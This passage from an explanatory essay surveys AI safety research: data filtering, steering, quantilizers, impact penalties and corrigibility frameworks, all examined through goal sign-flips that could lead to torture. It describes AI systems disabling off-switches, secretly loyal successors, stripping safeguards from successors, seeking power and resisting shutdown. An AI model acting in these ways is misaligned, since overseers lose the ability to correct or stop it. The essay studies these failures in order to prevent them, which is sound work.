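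The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. They first had to remove questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology, since choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. When the models had to rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

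O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps. So developers can produce lasting ignorance, at least in fairly small models and for one specialised subject.

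The effect of filtering didn't last when the models could look things up. In a test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model that had never read about torture could presumably learn about it from a single web page. If its goal were to find out what people value and act on those values, it would have a reason to look for that page.

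Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Models can learn from small pieces of text; GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They hid the medical tokens and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. The largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power.

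The filtered models could still recognise medical text as medical, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Yudkowsky's labellers would want a similar result for "dead or worse", with a system that can detect when an outcome belongs in that category but can't tell the outcomes within it apart. The filtering worked because the models had seen hardly any of the relevant words.

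Later studies suggest that this ignorance is less secure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on safe documents contains no information about a separate sample of harmful ones, but the safe documents may still teach it much of what it needs for the harmful task. The paper also reports rewriting the numbers inside O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model in a way that left all its answers the same. The unfiltered model then recovered the dangerous knowledge more slowly than the strictly filtered one, so slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks information.

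The results also depend on the kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that people could reverse the filtering with relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *DETER* (2026) reports that models can still learn about a subject after careful filtering. In its experiments, which also used medicine as the stand-in, actively suppressing the subject during pretraining made it much harder to teach the model that subject later.

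### When bad examples help

Leaving bad text out can make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The researchers then found the internal direction associated with toxic language and steered the models away from it during text generation.

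The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two standard tests. The last column shows how badly each model predicted ordinary web text, so lower is better there too.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
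| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was less toxic. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its general ability suffered less. On the other test, the clean model with strong steering did better than the 4chan model with weak steering. The benefit was greatest when about 10% of the data came from 4chan and shrank above that.

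Li and colleagues think a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. More examples give the model a cleaner representation. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers detected toxic text slightly better when its training data included 4chan posts.

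This complicates any attempt to leave the bottom of V out of a system. The more clearly a model represents what is bad, the more precisely developers can steer it away. If someone got the sign of the steering wrong, the same clarity would presumably make it easier to push the model towards what is bad, as with the vector for an evil character described earlier. Li and colleagues steered only away from toxicity, so nobody knows how large that effect would be.

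In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about AI, including stories about machines such as HAL 9000. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. For example, a model could make a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions no added text covered |
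|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Many of the good examples included the bad option and explained why the AI had avoided it. After all four models had received the same further training to make them safe and helpful, the one trained on extra stories of misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on unfiltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as Li and colleagues found with toxic language.

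Both studies used small models, and a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a system would do. Still, their results are evidence against the assumption that a model will behave better if it knows less about bad behaviour.

### Why suffering is harder to leave out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked on weapons biology but had mixed results with toxic text. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model can pick up a tendency such as being abusive from almost anywhere, because it requires no precise knowledge. They present this as a hypothesis, but it fits the later evidence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) taught models unwanted traits, then tried to prevent them, and found that removing tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits.

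*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic and says that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful propensities as well as harmful capabilities. That seems fair if the work includes adding good examples. Removing bad examples has worked much better against harmful capabilities than against harmful propensities.

Knowledge of suffering is somewhere between a scientific fact and a tendency, but in the training data it resembles toxicity much more than virology. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained without toxic text is still trained on the words that toxic text uses, because they appear in other contexts. Likewise, "pain", "fear" and "for ever" would remain in other text. Recipes include warnings about burns, and insurance policies set a payout for a lost hand. A filter that removed every sign of what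 hurts people would have to remove medicine, law, most history, nearly all fiction and much ordinary conversation.

A model could still infer much of the omitted part from the values that remained. If it knew how much people spend on anaesthetics, or how often they ask a vet to put down a suffering dog, it could work out that they consider some pain worse than death. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are rationally connected. That connection would help a machine learn all of them, but it would also make it hard for a designer to keep one part out.

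A designer might do better to leave out knowledge of how to cause extreme suffering than knowledge that people dread it. For example, keeping a badly injured body alive for years takes specialised knowledge that probably appears in few enough documents for a filter to find. But hospitals need the same knowledge, and a system that could read a medical textbook or run its own experiments could regain it.

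## Proposals that bound the goal or the search

Designers who can't keep human values out of a system could still limit the range of scores in its goal, or how hard it searches for a high score. The dath ilan safeguards call for ratings from 0 to 1. A designer can fit V into that range by rescaling or clipping it, but only clipping changes which outcomes come last.

### Rescaling and clipping

Rescaling shifts and shrinks the whole scale. Adding 100 to each value of V and dividing by 110 puts all four outcomes between 0 and 1. Clipping gives the worst outcomes the same score, as coarse labels do. The clipped function in the table uses the value of extinction as its floor and divides the result by 10. The reversed columns subtract each score from 1.

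| Outcome | V | Rescaled | Rescaled, reversed | Clipped | Clipped, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary life | 1 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 1 |
| Lasting torture | −100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lasting torture still ranks lowest under the rescaled function, so a system that reversed the function would still seek it. The clipped function gives torture and extinction the same value, so a system that reversed it would not prefer torture to extinction.

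A straight rescaling like this one doesn't change any decision, so the system would still choose certain extinction over the earlier gamble with a 1% chance of lasting torture. But if V has no lowest value, only a curve can fit it between 0 and 1. For example, the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−V/10)) gives the four outcomes scores of about 0.73, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.00005. The gamble now scores 0.52, so the system chooses it over extinction.

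The curve limits how far extreme stakes can dominate a decision. Under V, a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome rated −1 billion lowers the expected score by about 1,000 points, which outweighs everything else in the table. With the curve, the reduction is less than a millionth of a point.

The curve also weakens threats. In the earlier example, a system gave up 2 points of V to avoid a 10% chance of torture. A system using the curve would still give in at 10% but would refuse at 5%, whereas a system using V itself would give in at both. A threatener would also gain almost nothing by inventing something worse than lasting torture, though torture would remain the best threat available.

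The dath ilan rule adds that the system's everyday work should use most of the range from 0 to 1. The rescaled column fails this test because torture takes up so much of the scale that ordinary life and extinction are only 0.009 apart. A summary of the rules goes further and, read literally, calls for clipping, since it says the machine shouldn't rate the worst outcomes as worse than the ordinary ones it deals with.

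Clipping a system's values is easy to confuse with rescaling them. In a forum discussion of sign flips, someone suggested that a system whose values start at 0 would treat killing everyone as its minimum. That is true if the designers clipped the values at extinction, but not if they rescaled them.

### Sampling from a trusted set

A maximiser with a bounded goal still searches for the highest score. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search as well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, called a quantilizer. The quantilizer starts with a set of actions that people trust, each with a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

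MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market but not told to avoid causing a crash. A maximiser might crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would choose from the top tenth of the trades that human traders might make, and few of those would cause a crash.

The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

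Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted set when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01.

This derivation holds however the system ranks the actions. If an error reverses the goal, the quantilizer keeps the worst tenth of actions instead of the best, but each action is still at most 10 times as likely as it was before the selection. The invented figures below compare the reversed quantilizer with a reversed maximiser.

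| Result of the plan | Trusted people | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) | Reversed quantilizer | Reversed maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great success | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary result | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Costly failure | 9.999% | 0% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Disaster | 0.001% | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |

The reversed quantilizer does its job badly, but its chance of causing a disaster is only 1 in 10,000. If no trusted person would ever choose a plan that leads to lasting torture, the quantilizer can't choose one either. Unlike most proposals for avoiding fates worse than death, this protection doesn't require leaving V out of the goal.

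The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains two further results of Taylor's. First, no other method gives a better guarantee than quantilizing against harms that the designers forgot to include in the goal, because those harms might all lie in whichever action a method favours most. Second, if designers limit how much more likely any action may become, quantilizing gets the most expected utility within that limit. Rewarding a maximiser for choosing common actions doesn't give the same protection, because the maximiser still tends to settle on one action, which might be terrible.

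The same post points out that the guarantee assumes hidden effects can only be harmful. If some trusted actions have enormous hidden benefits, the quantilizer might discard them and do far worse overall than the people it learned from. Only imitating those people exactly, with a q of 1, would then be safe. This problem matters for a system's total effect on the world, but not for the chance of lasting torture alone, since a probability can't be negative.

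Repetition is a more serious problem. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, and a trusted person has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of taking each one. The chance of all ten is 1 in 10^30. A reversed quantilizer with a q of 0.01 could have a 1-in-10 chance of taking each step, which raises the chance of all ten to 1 in 10 billion. Choosing the whole ten-step plan at once would restore the original bound, but a system that works for years has to react to events nobody planned for. Keeping people alive in agony for a very long time would surely take many steps.

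A developer could approximate a quantilizer by having a language model write 100 plans and choosing the one with the highest rating. Because the program can choose only from those plans, the chance of choosing any given plan is at most 100 times the chance that the model writes it in one attempt, even if an error makes the program choose the lowest-rated plan. The language model still has to be trustworthy. If training on insecure code has made it hostile, the risk of a harmful plan is already too high, and the selection could multiply it by up to 100.

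The trusted set also limits what the system can achieve. If experts would produce a working cure once in a billion plans, q must be about one in a billion for the quantilizer to have a good chance of finding it. The guarantee then allows a billion times the experts' expected harm. One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimiser that must describe its plan in a short string of bits. With a q of 0.01, the string is under 7 bits long.

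A quantilizer might also delegate its work to a maximiser. MIRI argues that it will rarely do so if such delegation would be bizarre by the standards of the trusted set. This is less reassuring if the trusted people are AI developers, because building powerful optimisers is their job.

Clipping and quantilizing would work well together. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer that, when actions tie at the cut-off, divides the probability between them in proportion to how often each appears in the trusted set. If a clipped goal were reversed, extinction and torture would tie, and the system would choose torture over extinction only as often as trusted people would. If training left a small difference between their scores, the limit of 1/q would still apply.

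### Penalising changes in what the system can do

Another way to restrain a system is to penalise large effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure an effect by how much it changes the system's ability to pursue other goals. A factory robot that spills paint or breaks a machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including whichever goal its designers should have given it.

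They give the system several auxiliary goals, which can be random, and reduce its reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, s is the situation and a is the action. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the system could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. If doing nothing leaves a total ability of 10 and spilling paint leaves 9, the penalty is λ × 0.1.

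The penalty applies equally to increases and decreases in the system's ability to pursue goals. If people are about to switch the system off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would greatly increase its ability by comparison. A penalty on decreases alone would not penalize disabling the switch.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds, and it passed all five tests. The agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch. It also had to leave a moving pallet alone, and to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would destroy it without putting it back afterward. An ordinary learner failed the first three tests. By default the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects. But a version that learned by trial and error without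 a model of the world disabled its off-switch.

A machine might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, to keep its overall effect small. The vase test addresses this danger, which also appears in the dath ilan list. Turner and colleagues avoid it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the patient is well, killing them would be a new change with its own penalty.

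Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that did not affect its reward. The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which came from a network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random.

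| Task | Disturbance, compared with the same agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent penalized simply for changing any cell disturbed fewer green cells than one using this method in two of the tasks, but it usually earned no reward when yellow cells appeared at random. The weight λ also has to be chosen carefully, because raising it far enough made the agent stop moving. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed the agent's ability to do anything else, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and a λ above 1 kept the agent from ever finishing.

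The penalty is defined without reference to what people dread, and so is its reverse. If an error turned the penalty into a bonus, the system would seek the largest possible change in its abilities. If its total ability started at 10, switching itself off would change that total by 10, but seizing enough factories and power stations to raise it to 100 would change it by 90. The system would therefore probably struggle for control of everything useful. Many people might die as a result, but the bonus wouldn't reward the system for anyone's pain.

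That could change if designers replaced the random goals with useful ones, such as keeping patients comfortable. Turner and colleagues drew their grid-world rewards from between 0 and 1, so nothing could score below 0. If unrelieved pain scored below 0, a reversed penalty could reward causing patients pain that no later action could relieve, because this would lower the best attainable score more than killing them would. A floor at 0 removes that incentive, for the same reason that clipping does.

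The effect of a sign error again depends on which sign is reversed. If V is the task reward and only V is reversed, the penalty still discourages the large changes needed to torment a whole population, though it would have to be large enough to outweigh a reward of 100. If the whole formula is reversed, the system gains a reason to seek power as well as torture. Even a working penalty does little to prevent small-scale cruelty, because hurting one person in a locked room may hardly change what the system can do.

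### A goal that tolerates a sign flip

Stuart Armstrong also suggested a more practical version of his pair of excellent outcomes, described earlier. The system maximises X · U, where U is a value function between 0 and 1, and X is a trivial feature of the world that the system can easily set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch.

Normally the system sets X to 1 and maximises U. If an error makes it minimise X · U, it sets X to −1 and still maximises U. The table uses the rescaled V as U and gives the score the system can reach in each world by choosing the X that best serves its objective.

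| Outcome | U | Highest X · U | Lowest X · U (reversed system) | Highest X · (1 − U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ordinary life | 0.918 | 0.918 | −0.918 | 0.082 |
| Extinction | 0.909 | 0.909 | −0.909 | 0.091 |
| Lasting torture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reversed system chooses the outcome with the lowest number in its column, which is flourishing. It also chooses flourishing if the error reverses only U, because X can cancel that minus sign too. This makes the construction more robust than a decoy term, which fails if the error reverses V alone.

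The last column shows an error that X can't cancel. If 1 − U replaces U, the system seeks torture whichever way it sets the switch. This mistake is easy to make because a program that predicts whether an outcome is good usually outputs a probability, and reading the probability of "bad" instead gives exactly 1 − U.

Developers often subtract the average from a set of rewards to make training more stable. This doesn't affect which behaviour is best under an ordinary reward, but it does in Armstrong's construction. The four values of U average about 0.71, and subtracting that leaves flourishing at 0.29 and torture at −0.71. The system can then score 0.71 by setting X to −1 and causing torture, which is what a system with a reversed sign would do.

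The switch creates another weakness. If it breaks or an enemy jams it at −1, flourishing scores −1 and torture scores 0, so a system with the correct goal would try to cause torture. Threatening to jam the switch would therefore mean threatening everyone with torture.

The system also has an incentive to remove the switch from its successor's goal. Suppose it expects the successor to reach flourishing unless the successor's goal is reversed, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. If the successor keeps X, a reversal leads to flourishing with the switch at −1, which the original system rates at −1. Its expected score is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. If the successor pursues U alone and leaves the switch at 1, a reversal leads to torture, which the original system rates at 0. Its expected score is then 0.999, so it prefers this successor, even though it is more dangerous to people. Yudkowsky's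 objection to the decoy term also applies here.

Clipping U would help with several of these faults. If the system maximized 1 − U instead of the clipped U, or if the switch jammed at −1, extinction and torture would score the same. The system would still have no reason to keep people alive, but it would have no reason to torture them either.

### Safety objectives ranked above the task

Several of these ideas come together in a framework presented at a workshop in January 2026. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an assistant five objectives in order of priority:

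1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Leave the off-switch as accessible as it would have been anyway.
3. Say only things that are true.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects, using a version of Turner and colleagues' penalty for an assistant that can't see everything.
5. Do the task.

Making correction the only goal, as Harms suggests, would leave out the fifth. Nayebi keeps it but gives it so little weight that it can't outweigh the others. The assistant maximises

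α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where each weight is smaller than the one before it. Task scores can't go beyond B in either direction. Three further conditions keep the weights far enough apart:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/m

Here m is the size of the mildest penalty for an effect. If B is 1 and m is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet all the conditions. The task score can vary by at most 2 points, and even the mildest effect takes away 2.1, so the assistant never has a large effect just to do the task better.

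Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. According to the theorem, the best policy always waits, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its effects minimal, and does the task as well as it can within those limits. The first objective directly rewards waiting, which makes this result less surprising. The theorem contributes a proof that no combination of the other rewards could make breaking a safety rule worthwhile.

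A second theorem allows for imperfect learning. It limits the chance of a violation to C · ε, where ε combines errors in the learned objectives with errors in planning, and C depends on the safety margins. With the example weights, C is about 11, so an ε of 0.001 limits the chance of a violation to about 1.1%. Wider margins would lower this limit.

The theorem for many rounds covers only extremely short-sighted systems, which are poor models of an AI that could plan a catastrophe. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. Every safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights after the task's weight is multiplied by B. The margin that protects against large effects is always less than α₄, while the other conditions make S more than 4.5 times α₄. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. Such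 an assistant would value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Turner and colleagues' grid-world agents used a γ of 0.996.

Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be fully correctable and still do more harm than good. He rules this out for a single round by assuming that people switch the assistant off whenever their information suggests that acting would be worse, and that switching it off immediately would not be harmful on average. Both assumptions could fail in an emergency, or when a plan is too complicated for people to judge.

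The framework offers good protection if an error reverses only the task. The assistant would look for a terrible plan, but it would prefer one with little effect, describe it truthfully and wait for approval, which someone would presumably refuse. Reversing any one of the four safety objectives would be dangerous, but none of them refers to what people dread.

Reversing the total would be much worse. Although Nayebi describes the objectives as separate, the assistant adds them into one number, so one misplaced minus sign could reverse all five. The reversed assistant would score higher by acting without approval, lying and having enormous effects. The task could still affect its choice despite having a low weight, because many catastrophes might score equally on the other objectives, and the assistant would then choose between them by their task scores. Designers could remove this single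 point of failure by having the assistant compare plans on one objective at a time instead of adding the scores.

The content of the task score, V, therefore still matters. Nayebi writes that designers could "equivalently clip or scale" it to fit any range. The two methods are equivalent for his proofs, which need only a limit on the score's size. But if an assistant's total were reversed, scaling V would make lasting torture the tie-breaker, while clipping V at extinction would not.

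Nayebi also considers deliberate tampering, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible modified assistant, whether it will ever break the safety rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but an assistant that passes might break the rules on the next step. The framework hasn't been tested in experiments yet, and Nayebi says it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. Developers would first have to find reliable ways to train a model on each objective separately.

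## What is lost when a system cannot tell bad from worst

Clipping V at extinction makes a reversed goal much less dangerous, but it can lead a system to make a terrible choice even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose it must choose between two options that affect everyone. Option A has a 95% chance of flourishing and a 5% chance of lasting torture. Option B has a 90% chance of flourishing and a 10% chance of extinction.

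| Goal | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full V | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | B |
| Clipped V | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | A |

The system with the clipped goal chooses A because it rates a 5% chance of torture the same as a 5% chance of extinction. It would still choose A if the chance of torture were 9%. With the full V, a system would choose A only if that chance were below about 0.9%.

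The size of the mistake depends on how bad torture is. If V rated torture at −10 instead of −100, both options would score 9 and clipping would do no harm here. The assumption that some fates are far worse than death makes a reversed V so frightening, and it also makes the harm from clipping large.

We can compare the two dangers by assuming that a reversed V always leads to lasting torture and a reversed clipped V always leads to extinction. Clipping then raises the outcome by 100 points if the goal is reversed and lowers it by 4.5 points if a working system faces this choice. If every system faced it, clipping would be worthwhile only if the chance of reversal exceeded about 4.3%, more than a thousand times the forum estimate of 1 in 30,000. If only one system in 1,000 faced it, the threshold would be about 1 in 22,000. Nobody knows how often a powerful AI would face choices like this.

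### Where the loss matters

The loss matters most for a system that makes many risky decisions on behalf of a lot of people. Such a system might repeatedly replace a 0.1% chance of extinction with a 0.09% chance of lasting torture, and rate each swap as an improvement. After 100 swaps, the chance of lasting torture would be about 8.6%.

In much narrower work, the loss may never matter. None of an excavator's possible plans on a building site includes lasting torture, so a goal that treats outcomes worse than death as equal to death changes none of its decisions. But a hospital system with the same goal, though also narrow, might recommend an operation with a 5% risk of permanent agony over one with a 10% risk of death, whatever the patient would prefer.

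Supervision can make up for some of what the goal lacks. The task-directed AI that Yudkowsky imagines would describe the bad consequences of its plans to its operators, who know that torture is worse than death. They would reject option A if the system described it honestly. But if the system compared 1,000 plans and showed them only the highest-scoring one, they would see A and not B. They would have to ask for alternatives, and in an emergency they may not have time.

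### Near misses

A sign flip is one example of what Brian Tomasik calls a near miss, an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds but goes wrong in a way that causes great suffering. One of two cases he describes in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, is SignFlip, in which an AI represents V perfectly but an error makes it pursue −V. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

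In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The minds it creates suffer from something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects much less suffering per mind or planet than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any, but he still thinks the outcome would be terrifying.

Clipping helps in the first case but can make the second more likely. Suppose an AI has a design for a new kind of mind and estimates a 5% chance that such minds would find life worse than death. The full V would give it a strong reason to test the design further. If V were clipped, the AI would treat such lives as no worse than having no minds at all, and might create them without further testing.

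Tomasik notices a similar conflict between moral theories. "Positive utilitarianism", under which only happiness counts, would be the safest goal in SignFlip because, like a clipped value function, it gives no reason to cause suffering when reversed. But in MisconfiguredMinds the safest goal is negative utilitarianism, because a system that aims only to reduce suffering wouldn't try to fill the universe with happy minds.

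He also gives examples of near misses among people. In one, some Buddhists buy captive animals and free them as an act of mercy. Hunters now trap birds to meet the demand, wait for their release and trap them again, so the buyers end up paying for cruelty. The example supports MisconfiguredMinds better than SignFlip, since nobody involved is trying to make birds suffer.

### Whether better alignment makes things worse

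Tomasik thinks that near-miss risk rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. He compares it to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between. The risk is low with no research, because an AI then ends up with a goal far from human values, such as making paperclips, and low again with perfect research, because the AI then shares those values exactly.

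A toy model gives a curve of this shape. Suppose a project has probability x of pointing its AI at human values at all and, if it succeeds, the same probability of getting every important detail right. The chance of a near miss is then x(1 − x). The last two columns of the table show the expected value of V, assuming that a complete miss causes extinction and a near miss causes either lasting torture or extinction.

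| x | Misses entirely | Near miss | Success | Every near miss is torture | One near miss in 100 is torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 4% | −15.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% | −22.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% | −0.9 | 8.01 |

If every near miss led to lasting torture, aiming at human values would be better than not aiming at them only if x were above about 0.91. If only one in 100 did, every improvement shown in the table would be worth having. Whether alignment research is dangerous therefore depends on the share of near misses that are terrible as well as on the curve, and the only estimates of that share are guesses.

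Tomasik then asks whether it would be good for an AI to care about suffering. He supposes that the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that cares about suffering could at best prevent that millionth, whereas in SignFlip it would create as much suffering as possible. Caring about suffering therefore does more harm than good in expectation if the probability of SignFlip is above one in a million.

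The threshold is the share of suffering Tomasik assumed at the start. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that a reversed AI would cause no suffering if it had never learned to care about it. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether its conclusion is right. He suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure about writing it into an AI.

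The future will probably contain little happiness and few paperclips compared with what is possible, so reversing a goal of making more of either would lose little. Tomasik worries mainly about goals that aim to prevent something already rare.

### Indifferent machines

Yudkowsky's advice treats an AI with no interest in people as the lesser danger, but Tomasik doubts that it is. An AI that wants only paperclips might still run detailed simulations of people and animals to learn about them, and it would have no reason to spare them pain. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least share enough human values to avoid physical torture. Some near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what a sentient being is and create far fewer of them. Tomasik thinks something close to SignFlip could be so bad that near misses are still the greater danger overall, but he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm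 opinion.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he attaches numbers, which he calls made-up, to some of these intuitions. He gives a rogue AI −80 for painful experiments and simulations, and an AI inspired by human values −60, because human empathy might make its research more humane. But he also gives the human-inspired AI −100 for simulations that people want for their own sake, such as violent video games with conscious monsters.

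If he is right about indifferent AIs, a score of 0 for extinction may be too high, because the AI that causes the extinction in option B might go on to create suffering minds. With the full V, a system would still prefer B unless that outcome scored below −45 on average. But the advice to keep early AI away from human values would be less appealing, because dislike of suffering is one of the values left out.

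In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Lukas Gloor (2016), another researcher on risks of extreme suffering, raises a related problem for goals that are easy to satisfy. He compares a paperclip maximiser with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe. The maximiser would turn nearly everything into paperclips, leaving little for other projects. The protector would have no better use for a galaxy's resources than defence, research and simulations, any of which might involve minds that suffer. Gloor concludes that people should steer uncontrolled AI away from goals like the protector's, but adds that protectors may be easier to compromise with.

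This is a problem for the bounded goals described earlier, because a system close to its highest possible score is in much the same position as the protector. Whether it would cause suffering depends on whether programs doing research can suffer. Gloor thinks they might, because evolution has produced many sentient minds, but considers this weak evidence.

### The case for learning V in full

Supporters of value learning worry that an AI with a fixed goal will keep pursuing it after the goal has stopped making sense. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a robot babysitter programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the robot still tries to take them while their mother blocks the door.

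Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes an approach called assistance games, in which the robot tries to maximise the mother's utility function. It doesn't know that function and has to infer it from what she does. When she blocks the door, it concludes that she doesn't want the children to go.

Such uncertainty could avoid the mistake that clipping causes. Suppose a system thinks there is a 20% chance that people rate lasting torture at −100 and an 80% chance that they rate it at 0, the same as extinction. Its average rating for torture would be −20, so option A would score 8.5 and the system would choose B. In this example, it would choose B as long as it gave the worse rating a probability above 10%. A clipped goal in effect gives that rating no weight. But reversing the uncertain system's goal would still put torture above extinction, so the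 system doesn't have the protection that clipping provides.

Supporters also hope that an uncertain AI will let people switch it off. Suppose it has been making blue paperclips and its programmer reaches for the switch. It now assigns equal probability to people wanting red paperclips or yellow staples, so if it picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they actually want, which may score better by the AI's own uncertain standards.

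Researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, reply that the AI would do better to resist, keep learning until it knew all its method could teach it about human preferences, and then act on the result. If the method were slightly wrong, the AI would confidently pursue the wrong goal and have no more reason to defer to people.

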